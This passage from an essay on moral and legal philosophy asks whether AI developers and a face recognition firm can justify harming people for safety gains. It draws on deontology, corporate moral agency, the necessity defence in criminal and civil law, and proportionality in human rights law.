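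On this view, the laboratory still has duties to the people it harms, even when it chooses the better option. It should explain the bias to dialect writers, restore their accounts quickly and compensate them for the jobs and benefits they lost. Someone who thinks the filter infringes the writers' rights without violating them can ask for much the same. Ruth Barcan Marcus added that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that they face fewer such conflicts. The laboratory could test its next filter on the dialect before release and keep the ability to switch the chatbot off. If it sells another product that it can't recall, it will have a much weaker excuse the next time all its options do harm.

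### Rights on the other side

A developer could argue that it is trapped on a larger scale, because stopping would put everyone in more danger, and they have rights too. Their right not to be killed is certainly stronger than the teacher's right over her old forum post. But they hold that right against whoever would kill them. The face recognition firm wouldn't be killing them, so they could claim at most its help. A laboratory whose own models could kill them faces a real conflict only if it can neither avoid building the models nor switch them off.

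People who may live centuries from now are a harder case. Floris (2026) argues in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* that they already have rights because they are "expected persons", people sufficiently likely to exist. In his view, spending money on trivial pleasures today instead of limiting severe climate change wrongs people who will live in two thousand years, even if a generation in between solves the problem and nobody suffers.

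Floris thinks future people's rights are weaker than those of people alive now. He argues that being likely to become a person matters only because being a person does, so it gives someone a lower moral status. In the same way, the chance to educate a poor community is valuable only because it could lead to education, so the education itself is worth more. If the money for limiting climate change could instead feed people who are hungry today, and the interests on each side were equally weighty, he thinks the hungry should come first. But a future person's vital interest can still, in his view, outweigh a trivial interest of someone alive now.

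That ranking is hard to accept in some cases. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood, it seems just as bad for a child to step on it in a hundred years as next week. Floris can reply that the later child will have equal status once she exists, but under the ranking the child's claim is still weaker today, when someone has to decide whether to pick up the glass.

Floris's argument also applies better to a catastrophe with survivors than to extinction. Survivors' descendants might live in misery because of what a laboratory did. Extinction would leave no descendants to suffer, and he doesn't show that expected persons have a right to be born.

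Even if future people had weaker rights than present people, that might not protect the ten people whom the firm's software sends to jail. On Bostrom's cautious estimate, the firm's safety gain is worth 10 billion lives. If each future life counted for only a thousandth as much as a present one, the gain would still be worth 10 million present lives, or a million for each person jailed. Future people's lower status would protect the ten only if the claims of different people can't be added together.

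### Can a firm defend its products as one package?

The developer might argue that critics should judge all its actions together. The best support for this is Huemer's case of Mary and the two prisoners on torture machines. He uses it against *weak deontology*, the view that some ways of harming a person are wrong even when they bring others a somewhat greater benefit. The case looks like this with a harm of one unit and a benefit of two.

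| What Mary does | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns only the dial that hurts A | −1 | +2 |
| Turns only the dial that hurts B | +2 | −1 |
| Turns both | +1 | +1 |

Huemer argues as follows.

1. If one act is wrong, and another is wrong even given that someone does the first, then doing both is wrong.
2. Weak deontology forbids hurting A to help B.
3. It also forbids hurting B to help A, even if Mary has just hurt A.
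4. So it forbids turning both dials.
5. But turning both dials helps both prisoners and isn't wrong, so weak deontology is false.

Huemer thinks that whether conduct is permissible can't depend on how someone divides it into acts, so it doesn't help to reply that turning both dials is really a single act. *The biggest problem with deontology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a version with money. If someone takes a dollar from each of two people and each time gives two dollars to the other person, the result is the same as if each had received a dollar, and it is hard to see anything wrong with that.

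A deontologist's best reply is to reject the third step. Once Mary is carrying out a plan that benefits both prisoners, she can justify each turn of a dial to the person it hurts. Huemer answers with a version in which she hurts A to help B, quits her job, and meets the same two prisoners ten years later. Hurting B to help A would surely be wrong then, so he asks why it should be permissible after a delay of one second. But the delay matters if Mary had no plan, because ten years earlier she could not have told A that he would end up better off.

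This reply helps a firm only if its package benefits each person it harms, so it doesn't help the face recognition firm. It applies better to the chatbot, because many dialect writers would rather have a chatbot with a biased filter than no chatbot.

Huemer notes a further problem with judging acts together. Someone could save a man's life and then beat him up, and the man would still be better off on balance, but the rescue wouldn't justify the beating. A package defence therefore has to show that each harmful part is essential to the overall benefit. The laboratory can defend the filter this way, but it can no longer defend the bias once its engineers know how to remove it.

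A whole industry might make the same argument. *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?*, a blog post, divides the two harmful acts between two people. Each person can reduce a different victim's pain by two units, but only by adding one unit to the other victim's. If both victims start at level three and both people act, each victim ends at level two. Two companies could likewise leave everyone better off by harming each other's customers. But the benefit to each company's victims comes from the other company, so neither can promise its own victims that they will end up better off.

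### Evidence that a developer is trapped

The most useful evidence might come from past outages. If the chatbot once went down for a day, records from the laboratory and its rivals could show how many users switched, and whether people asking about poisons were among them. A one-day outage is a poor guide to what would happen over three months, but it would be better evidence than an executive's guess about who would take over.

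Contracts and engineering records could show whether the laboratory can switch off its product, and which customers would suffer immediate harm if it did. Board minutes could show whether directors ever considered a pause, or rejected it because of the lost revenue. Losing revenue is unpleasant for shareholders, but it isn't the kind of harm that would leave the laboratory with only harmful options.

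The laboratory's claim to be trapped would be much more believable if, after discovering the bias, it had told users, paid people to review locked accounts and asked regulators to require filters from every company. The claim would be less believable if the three-month repair were still unfinished a year later.

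## Can a company be bound by moral constraints?

When the arrested man complains about the face recognition company, he may mean the company itself and not only the people who run it. But a company has no body or conscience, and it acts only through people. If only people have moral duties, a constraint against jailing the innocent binds the company's executives and staff but not the company itself.

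### A judgement that no director holds

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents, which form judgements and goals of their own and act on them. Their best-known example is about voting, and it applies well to a company board. Suppose three directors agree that the firm must stop supplying a police force if wrongful arrests will follow, if the firm would share the blame for them, and if only stopping would prevent them.

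| | Arrests will follow | The firm would share the blame | Only stopping would prevent them | Stop selling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on all four questions, it contradicts itself by accepting every reason for stopping but refusing to stop. It can avoid this by voting only on the reasons and accepting whatever follows. The firm then concludes that it must stop, though every director thinks otherwise. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining people's judgements can treat every person and every question alike and still guarantee consistent answers. A company that has to keep its contracts and policies consistent therefore can't just copy what most of its members think.

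One objection is that directors vote strategically. Director A wants to keep selling and can foresee that honest votes on the reasons would end the sales. If she falsely votes no on whether arrests will follow, that motion fails by two votes to one and the sales continue. An observer who treated the firm as a single mind would conclude that it doubted the arrests, even though two of its three directors expected them. So some company decisions are really manoeuvres by a few people. But Director A's manoeuvre works only because the staff will act on the official result.

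Stephanie Collins, in *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, argues that organisations are real, and her argument doesn't depend on votes. She imagines a bureaucrat who secretly campaigns against a new coal mine at weekends but at work helps to implement Australia's decision to permit it. The bureaucrat's own beliefs and wishes can't explain what she does at work unless one adds that Australia permitted the mine. Other officials could have reached the same decision in another way, such as through legislation or a court ruling. Collins also concludes that members are literally parts of their organisations, as an engine is part of a motorcycle.

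### What makes a company answerable

Being answerable takes more than agency, since a cat is also an agent. *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?* summarises Pettit's requirements as autonomy, normative judgement and the capacity for self-control. The face recognition firm seems to meet all three. It can decide whether to sell, it has records of past arrests and people who can judge whether causing more would be wrong, and its managers can make the staff carry out the decision.

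Collins thinks a wrongdoer must also be capable of being aware of its own wrongdoing. She argues that an organisation feels guilt when its members feel it in the course of their jobs, just as a motorcycle gets its colour from its parts. *Corporate Moral Credit* defends a less demanding view, on which a company can show moral concern through its decision-making procedures even if it has no feelings or consciousness.

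Having a duty may not require feelings, even if being blamed does. A company can be bound by a moral constraint if it can recognise and follow it. The firm could forbid sales to police forces that arrest people on a match alone, and dismiss any salesman who ignored the ban.

*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* argues that corporate responsibility achieves no desirable end that people couldn't achieve without it, and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?* develops one such conflict, arguing that if companies meet Pettit's requirements, a liberal democracy should let them vote. That result would be unwelcome, but a company can have duties without having political rights. Its members can already vote as citizens, and a second vote through the company would give some of them more say than their neighbours.

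A "responsibility deficit" is a serious harm for which no individual deserves much blame. Suppose an engineer at the face recognition firm lowers the matching threshold because she expects examiners to check the results, while a finance manager cuts the examiners because he believes the threshold is strict. Each has good reason to trust the other. Collins thinks divided labour and chains of command often reduce individual blame in this way.

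Her main example is the Australian inquiry that reported in 2019 on banks that had, among other things, charged fees to dead customers. The inquiry condemned a culture of "dishonesty and greed", but Australian law generally treats a company as having committed a crime only if an employee, agent or officer has committed one. A sceptic could answer that the directors should have checked how the company's parts fitted together, since that is their job. This is often true, so the deficit may be smaller than it looks.

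### Is a company like a government?

A company could have duties but no constraints if all its duties were to produce good results. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) defend a limited version of this view for governments. Suppose officials must choose between two sets of policies against murder that differ only in that one includes the death penalty, and suppose that each execution deters eighteen murders. Officials who reject the death penalty can't say that they merely failed to act, because the country will have some policy on murder whatever they do, and they have chosen the one with more deaths.

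Sunstein and Vermeule allow that the difference between acts and omissions may matter for individuals. People who injure others usually have worse characters than people who fail to help. A duty to help everyone would leave nobody free to live their own life, and a legal system could hardly assess every failure to help. But officials can't complain of losing their liberty when citizens ask them to act against domestic violence.

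A developer might welcome this argument, because if it applied to companies, letting 8,000 people die by ending safety research would be as bad as killing them, and the firm's expected benefit would easily outweigh its ten arrests.

Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, agrees that governments can't help acting but thinks Sunstein and Vermeule have attacked the wrong distinction. Most deontologists care about the difference between doing and allowing harm. Without that difference, the US government would have "killed" the 12,545 people whose deaths one study attributes to the repeal of federal speed limits in 1995. *Killing in Good Conscience* objects that the argument for executions would also justify other injustices by the state. Steiker adds, in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*, that even if a government has a special duty to protect people, the murders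 it fails to deter are not morally equivalent to executions.

Lee doubts that the difference between doing and allowing settles what a state may do, because a state owes its people protection. He imagines a woman in a prison camp who can free five children only by shooting another prisoner. Perhaps she must refuse, but the case is much harder if the children are her own. He proposes that the state's duty to protect comes with limits. Parents might let a summer camp look after their child on condition that it asks them before giving any medicine, except in an emergency. Citizens similarly let the state punish people on condition that it first proves their guilt.

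Unlike a government, a private firm is unelected, has no general duty to protect the public, and can decline to sell without leaving the country in need of a policy. A laboratory comes a little closer to governing when it decides what a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will refuse to do, since any setting will allow some harm. It may also have a duty to act against dangers it created, and Sunstein and Vermeule point out that an omission can count as an action for someone who created the danger. But by Lee's reasoning, a laboratory that claims a government's responsibility for human survival should also accept a government's limits, including the rule against jailing people without proof.

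In "Intending, Foreseeing, and the State" (2007), which is about governments, David Enoch doubts that double effect applies to institutions. His doubt carries over to companies more easily, because it doesn't depend on a duty to protect the public. Many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions, and the man in jail has little reason to care what each executive intended. If intention doesn't matter for companies, the firm can't excuse the ten arrests by saying it didn't intend them. A company that experimented on the public would, like the firm, still be doing harm, but the charge against it would be weaker, since harming people on purpose would be no worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect.

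### No life of its own

Most people think that individuals may live their own lives instead of always doing the most good. A woman may finish her degree, for example, instead of working overtime for famine relief. Scheffler calls this permission an *agent-centred prerogative*. A company has no friends, ambitions or integrity to protect, so it's hard to see why it should have such a permission for its own sake. The face recognition firm can't justify refusing to hire examiners by saying that it needs room for personal projects.

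A company may have as strict a duty as anyone not to harm people, even if it has less freedom to favour itself. On Kamm's account, constraints come from the status of the person harmed, and the arrested man has that status whether a spiteful neighbour or a company helps to put him in jail. If the purpose of constraints were instead to let people keep a clean conscience, they would not apply to a company, for the same reason that it may have less freedom to favour itself.

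Taken literally, this would oblige every company to give its profits to whatever did the most good. A company's owners can reply that people may still live their own lives when they invest together. That permission then belongs to the investors and staff, and it covers only what each may do alone. An investor may keep her dividends instead of giving them to charity, but she may not send an innocent man to jail to increase them.

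### Staff, directors and investors

Collins counts directors, ordinary employees and shareholders as members of a company, but not its customers or suppliers. Members can share in the company's wrongs as *enactors*, *endorsers* or *omitters*. At the face recognition firm, a manager who approves a sale to a careless police force would be an enactor. A shareholder who knows about the arrests and votes for the sales strategy would be an endorser, and a director who never asks about the arrests would be an omitter.

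Collins argues in *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?* that members are excused from blame only if they use their role to signal disavowal. The bureaucrat's weekend campaign therefore wouldn't excuse her, because she campaigns as a private citizen. An engineer at the firm would have to object at work, perhaps by refusing to approve a release. This seems too harsh on a cleaner who has never heard of the arrests, and too lenient on an engineer who protests every week but keeps improving the product. Blame should depend more on what people contribute and could have known than on what they signal.

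The same problem arises in deciding who pays. Collins would divide the cost of repair according to how far each member took part in the wrong, though others may owe something because they benefited or are well placed to repair the damage. If the firm owes the ten jailed people $10 million and pays from general funds, all its shareholders bear the loss, including pension savers who knew nothing. It would be fairer to take the money first from the bonuses of the executives who refused to hire examiners.

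In an online debate about working at AI laboratories, an Anthropic employee who helps make models more capable argued that taking such a job usually breaches no moral constraint, because most staff don't believe that their work does great harm. The employee thought critics should accuse people of breaching constraints only over specific acts, such as breaking a commitment. One critic answered that tobacco kills about eight million people a year, while superintelligence could kill eight billion. Another argued that ignorance doesn't remove responsibility, and gave the example that people who work hard for a company that turns out to be a scam should help the customers it robbed.

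The employee's defence does more to reduce blame than to show that taking the job is permissible. Someone who sincerely believes that a job reduces the danger is less wicked than someone who doesn't care, but may still be wrong to take it. The employee also put the chance that the work was a horrible mistake at about 25%. That leaves at most 75% confidence that it does good, well short of the 95% that Saunders suggested, and the people who would die if it was a mistake never agreed to the risk.

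The debate was about catastrophe, but for present harms, an employee's tasks matter more than their choice of employer. If copying the teacher's post without asking wrongs her, the person who chose to include the forum in the training data is directly involved in that wrong. A colleague who tests models for dangerous behaviour is much less involved, even if her salary comes from sales of the same product.

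### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, so the law requires their directors to balance other interests against profit. These directors therefore cannot claim, as directors of ordinary companies sometimes do, that they owe it to shareholders to put profit first.

But the people a company affects can't enforce the balance. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, directors owe outsiders no duty merely because the company's conduct affects them. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. People the company injures can still sue it for ordinary wrongs such as negligence, just as they could sue any other business.

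When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This helps protect safety from the pursuit of profit. It does less to protect people whose rights would have to be violated to improve safety, because a board with a mission to benefit humanity may find it easier to justify harming a few people. A company could put a real constraint in its charter, such as a ban on selling products that it knows will send innocent people to jail, but public benefit status doesn't require one.

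### If the company cannot bear the duty

Even if the sceptics are right that the face recognition firm can't have moral duties, the arrested man still holds his right against everyone who might help to jail him. Directors who approve the sales, knowing that about ten innocent people will go to jail, have to answer to him. So does any manager who hid the arrests from them. None of them can say the duty was the company's, since on the sceptics' view the company can't have one.

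He may have nobody to blame if the engineer and the finance manager each reasonably trusted the other and the directors had made a proper effort to find such gaps. The people who profited from the sales should still compensate him. Courts can order the firm to pay without deciding whether it is a moral agent, just as businesses are expected to respect human rights under international standards that don't settle the question. But if the firm goes bankrupt, limited liability usually protects its shareholders' other assets, so he could have a good claim and nobody to pay it. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the firm to buy insurance before it sells to the police.

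## The necessity defence in criminal and civil law

A company that is sued or prosecuted might argue that it broke the law to prevent something worse, which is called the *necessity defence*. A hiker who breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard can use this defence, and if it succeeds, she is not guilty of a crime. The necessity defence is the legal doctrine closest to the claim that a safety gain can justify a present harm.

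### The choice-of-evils rule

Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's 1962 template for American criminal law, sets out the defence. If someone believes an act is necessary to avoid a harm or evil to themselves or another person, the act is justified on three conditions.

1. The evil they are trying to avoid is greater than the one that the law they broke is meant to prevent.
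2. The law doesn't already contain exceptions or defences that deal with the specific situation.
3. Legislators have not otherwise plainly shown that they meant to exclude the justification.

Under a further clause, a defendant who was reckless or negligent in creating the situation, or in judging that the act was necessary, loses the defence to any charge that requires only recklessness or negligence. If a camper carelessly starts a forest fire, then burns down a stranger's barn to make a firebreak that saves a town, a court could convict him of an offence that requires only carelessness, but not of deliberate arson.

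The first condition looks almost consequentialist. Under the drafters' commentary, the defence covers someone who breaks a dike and floods a farm to save a whole town. But the court decides which evil is greater, whatever the defendant thought. Many courts also add requirements that the Code leaves out. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), where protesters had splashed fake blood around a tax office, a federal appeals court required an imminent harm, a direct causal link between the crime and preventing that harm, and no legal alternative. California's standard jury instructions also require that the defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

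### A laboratory in the dock

Suppose prosecutors charge a laboratory with stealing private medical records, and its directors plead that their research on the records lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. Even if they sincerely believe this, under the Code they must also have believed that the theft was necessary to avoid the harm, and on their own figures it will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. They could fairly reply that the harm they avoided was the risk itself, just as a driver may speed to hospital with a patient who might have lived anyway. But then the court has to weigh the theft against a one-in-a-million risk of extinction rather than against extinction itself.

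The directors could still win that comparison if the court accepted their estimate and multiplied it by eight billion lives. They would have more trouble with the conditions about legislation. American medical privacy rules already allow some approved research and some disclosures to prevent a serious and imminent threat. A laboratory that meets neither exception is asking the court to create a new one. In 2001 the US Supreme Court refused to let a cannabis cooperative plead medical necessity, because Congress had already decided that the drug had no accepted medical use and had allowed it only for approved research.

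The clause about fault wouldn't remove the defence even if the laboratory had been reckless, because stealing records is a deliberate offence. The laboratory could also dispute that it was reckless. It can't say that it was unaware of the danger if its staff put the chance of extinction above 10%, but under the Code, recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the directors would say that their models make the world safer on balance. California's rule is stricter, because a substantial contribution to the emergency is enough to defeat the defence.

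There is a good reason to deny the defence to people who caused the emergency, since they could otherwise create one as an excuse to break the law. But the legal scholar Paul Robinson pointed out in 1985 that denying it altogether gives a camper whose fire threatens a town a reason to let the town burn rather than burn a barn to stop the fire. He proposed judging the two acts separately, so that the camper may burn the barn but is liable for starting the fire. Likewise, a laboratory could have a defence for an emergency measure that made a released model safe, and still face punishment for releasing it.

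The necessity defence fails most clearly on imminence and alternatives. The catastrophe may be years away, and the laboratory could ask patients for their records, apply to a regulator or not train the model. The face recognition firm has a stronger case on fault, since it adds nothing to the danger from advanced AI. But it could prevent eight of the ten arrests by hiring examiners, so it can't claim that those eight were necessary.

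### Killing one person to save others

In July 1884 the English yacht Mignonette sank in the South Atlantic, leaving its crew of four in a small boat with almost no food. After nearly three weeks, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was 17 and the weakest of them. A ship rescued the three survivors four days later. The jury found that the survivors would probably have died if they had not eaten him.

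The judges convicted Dudley and Stephens of murder. Lord Coleridge asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" He noted that the men had chosen Parker, the weakest and youngest, though killing him was no more necessary than killing one of the others. The Crown then commuted their death sentences to six months in prison.

English judges did permit a killing in *Re A* (2000), a case about conjoined twins whom the court called Jodie and Mary. Mary was alive only because Jodie's heart pumped blood for both, and doctors expected the strain to kill both within months. Separation would kill Mary at once but give Jodie a good chance of a normal life. The parents refused consent, but the Court of Appeal allowed the operation, and Mary died during it.

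The three judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity and distinguished the lifeboat case because nobody had to choose a victim, since Mary could not survive whatever the doctors did. Lord Justice Ward compared the operation to self-defence, since Mary's dependence was killing her sister. He limited the decision to cases where one person cannot survive and, by staying alive, will soon kill another who could.

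The ten people jailed because of the firm's software are more like Parker. They were in no special danger before the firm made its sales, and they threaten nobody. The firm doesn't choose them by name, but if its software makes more mistakes with Black women's faces, Black women bear more of the burden, much as the weakest man in the boat did. Courts are far more willing to accept necessity for lesser harms than for murder, so the lifeboat case doesn't rule out the defence for a night in jail or a copied forum post.

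### Why a defence cannot serve as a policy

In 1999, Israel's Supreme Court considered whether the country's security service could rely on necessity as legal authority for its interrogation methods. Under official directives, its interrogators had been shaking suspects violently, tying them in painful positions and depriving them of sleep. The state argued that an interrogator who did this to find a bomb would have a necessity defence, so the service could tell its staff in advance when they were allowed to do it.

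The court accepted that an interrogator might have such a defence at trial, but held that this didn't give an agency the power to make rules permitting the same conduct in future. In its view, necessity concerns one person's improvised response to an unforeseen event. If the state wanted its interrogators to have the power to act this way, parliament would have to pass a law.

This judgment bears directly on the face recognition firm, which knows each January that its sales will put about ten innocent people in jail that year and plans to go ahead. Even if an extraordinary emergency could excuse a single arrest, that excuse wouldn't authorize a business plan that includes ten a year. A company with time to write a policy also has time to ask legislators for permission. The doctors in *Re A* went to court before they operated, even though they expected both twins to die within months without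 surgery.

The court's distinction has been hard to maintain. In *Abu Ghosh* (2017) it declined to order a criminal investigation of interrogators who had used force after consulting superiors under internal guidelines. Critics argue that such guidelines amount to the standing authority that the court denied in 1999. A company that wrote a procedure for approving "exceptional" infringements would likewise risk making them routine.

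### When a state helped to cause the danger

International law has its own necessity defence, in Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. A state may plead necessity only if breaking its obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach also must not have seriously impaired an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community. A state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, though according to the commission's commentary the contribution has to be substantial, not merely incidental.

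Hungary had made a similar plea after it abandoned a dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia, citing dangers to the environment and to Budapest's water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that the dangers were too uncertain, that Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and that it had helped cause the situation. But the court added that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. The Israeli court similarly accepted that a bomb set to explode in weeks could justify acting now if the explosion was certain and there was no other way to prevent it.

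A developer could use this argument, because if the only chance to make AI safe comes years before the disaster, it would be foolish to wait until the disaster is close. But both courts asked for near-certainty that the danger would materialise, and even Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% falls far short of that.

Tribunals can also disagree about who contributed to a crisis. After Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, one arbitration tribunal found that the government's own policies had contributed substantially, while another found no serious evidence that they had. A laboratory that trains the dangerous models would be an easier case, but tribunals might disagree about a company that merely drew investors into AI.

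### The protesters who pleaded necessity over AI

The people who have tried to use this defence over AI were protesting against a developer. Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing advanced AI. Before an earlier trial date for two of its members, the group announced that it would plead necessity because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone".

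On Saturday 22 February 2025, when the offices were closed, protesters chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, KQED reported. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*, police told the protesters that they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused.

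Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, was the first of them to stand trial in San Francisco. She had told reporters she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, and the defence had subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify about the danger, but a judge quashed the subpoena (Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*). The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for her.

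In 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts, including trespass and unlawful assembly. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed one count, interfering with a business, on free speech grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven. According to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), she was apparently the first person jailed for a protest specifically against AI development, and the jury was not convinced that her fears justified breaking the law.

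This verdict does not establish that AI risk can never support the defence, because a jury's verdict sets no precedent. Neither Gazetteer SF nor the district attorney reports whether the judge let the jury consider necessity. Other activists have had mixed results. In April 2026 the California appeals court that covers San Francisco rejected Wayne Hsiung's necessity argument but overturned two of his three convictions for taking birds from farms (California Farm Bureau, *The People V. Wayne Hsiung*, 2026). It overturned them because the jury should have been able to consider whether he believed that his conduct was lawful. His lawyer told Local News Matters that the court had also refused to exclude animals from the necessity defence altogether.

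The climate activist Ken Ward did better in Washington state after he helped shut down oil pipelines in 2016. An appeals court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had kept all evidence of necessity from the jury (Legal Newsline's *Environmental activist's conviction overturned*). The court ruled that he was entitled to argue necessity, but it did not find that the argument was correct.

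Kaufmyn had a better case than a laboratory in that she had done nothing to create the danger, and a chained door on a Saturday harmed hardly anyone. But the blockade was unlikely to stop AI development, and she could have protested legally a few feet away. If necessity doesn't excuse her, it is hard to see how it could excuse a company that sends innocent people to jail for a one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction.

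A developer should also be careful about asking for a more generous rule. If its belief that its work lowers the risk of extinction could justify stealing medical records, a protester's belief that the same work raises the risk could justify wrecking the developer's data centre. A court would have to decide which of them was right about the risk, and there's no reason to expect it could.

### Where law and morality part

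The lack of a legal defence doesn't prove that an act was wrong. Judges keep necessity narrow partly because they worry about mistaken or dishonest defendants, and because they want to leave policy to legislators. So an act might be morally justified even if no court could safely excuse it. The six-month sentences in the lifeboat case suggest that the Crown saw a difference between upholding the rule and condemning the men.

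Morality can also be stricter than the law. Selling face recognition software to the police is generally not a crime, so the firm that sells it does not need a necessity defence. But a man wrongly jailed because of the software can still say that the firm wronged him.

Some of the legal conditions are also good moral conditions. For example, people should look for a less harmful option first, which plausible versions of double effect also require. Imminence seems less important in itself. A distant danger usually leaves time for other solutions, but if an asteroid were certain to hit in twenty years and people could deflect it only now, the time left before impact would not be a reason to wait.

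The law doesn't settle whether rights are constraints. The Model Penal Code permits any act that avoids a greater evil, if the Code's other conditions are met, but the English ruling in Dudley and Stephens, the lifeboat case, forbids a killing that probably saved three lives. Threshold deontologists can cite the lesser crimes that courts excuse, while absolutists can cite the English judges' refusal to excuse murder.

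### Paying for a justified harm

In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The wind repeatedly threw the ship against the dock, doing $500 of damage to the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), Minnesota's supreme court found that the crew had acted prudently, but still made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The court compared them to a starving man who may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can.

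The philosopher Joel Feinberg made a similar point about the hiker in the blizzard. She may break into the cabin and burn the furniture to keep warm, but she owes the owner compensation because she infringed his right, even though she didn't violate it. Even if a safety gain justified the firm's sales, the ten people the firm helped to jail would still have a claim against it. The executives couldn't refuse to pay by arguing that the money would save more lives in research, just as having a better use for the $500 wouldn't have entitled the shipowner to keep it.

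Two judges dissented in the *Vincent* case, arguing that a dock owner who contracts to moor ships accepts the risk of storms. An AI developer could not use that argument against people who never dealt with the developer.

A developer might prefer an older rule about *public necessity*, which covers harm done to protect a whole community. When fire swept San Francisco in 1849, the city's chief magistrate had a house blown up to stop it spreading, and California's supreme court later refused the owner compensation. A developer that says it is protecting humanity could claim the same treatment. But the firm is a private business that earns money from its sales, and the public benefit is a poor reason for leaving ten people to bear the whole loss. In 1991, Minnesota's supreme court ordered Minneapolis to pay a woman whose house the police had wrecked while catching a suspect hiding there, reasoning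 that she should not have to bear the loss alone if everyone gained from the damage.

Compensation is easier to arrange for copied data than for a wrongful arrest. A laboratory that owed a dollar to each of 100 million people could pay them all for $100 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though it would have difficulty finding them. A man who has spent months in jail is easy to find, but no sum gives him back the time, and paying him doesn't entitle the firm to jail more people.

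## Proportionality in human rights law

A government that interferes with people's rights usually argues that the right itself permits the interference, whereas a company that pleads necessity asks a court to excuse it for breaking a rule. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, protects private life but permits interference that has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as public safety. To decide whether a government has met that standard, courts apply *proportionality*, a staged test of whether an interference with a right is justified.

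### The four stages

British judges ask four questions about proportionality, which the Court of Appeal listed in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), a case about police face recognition.

1. *Legitimate aim.* Is the government's objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. *Suitability.* Is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. *Least intrusive means.* Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
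4. *Balance.* Given how severe the consequences are, has the government struck a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

A measure has to pass every stage. Few fail on the aim, because governments rarely state an illegitimate one. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, the legal philosopher Robert Alexy describes two laws that failed later stages at Germany's Constitutional Court. One required people who wanted to hunt only with falcons to pass a shooting exam. It was unsuitable because the exam did nothing to make them better falconers. The other banned sweets made of puffed rice, including Easter rabbits, because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The ban was not the least intrusive means, because a label would have protected shoppers just as well.

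In the balancing example, a satirical magazine called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks, which the Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with free expression. "Born murderer" appeared among a series of joke names and did him moderate harm at most, so it couldn't justify damages. "Cripple" humiliated him, which made the harm as serious as the interference, so the court let the damages for that insult stand.

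### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy expresses the balancing stage as a fraction:

weight of the right against the aim = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and I₂ is how seriously the aim would suffer without the measure. W₁ and W₂ are *abstract weights*, the importance of the right and the aim apart from the case at hand. R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the assumptions on each side. Alexy scores seriousness and abstract weight as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). Reliability is 1 if the assumptions are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are only "not evidently false". The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the aim prevails if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which leaves the legislature free to choose.

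Suppose a government orders hospitals to give psychiatric records to AI safety researchers because its advisers, on weak evidence, fear a catastrophe. The interference with patients' privacy is serious and certain.

| Assumptions | Privacy (I × W × R) | Survival (I × W × R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal abstract weights | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 × ¼ = 1 | 4, privacy prevails |
| Survival has weight 4 | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4 | 1, stalemate |
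| Weight 4 and plausible evidence | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 4 × ½ = 8 | ½, survival prevails |
| Weight 4, poor evidence, and the records make little difference | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 1 × 4 × ¼ = 1 | 4, privacy prevails |
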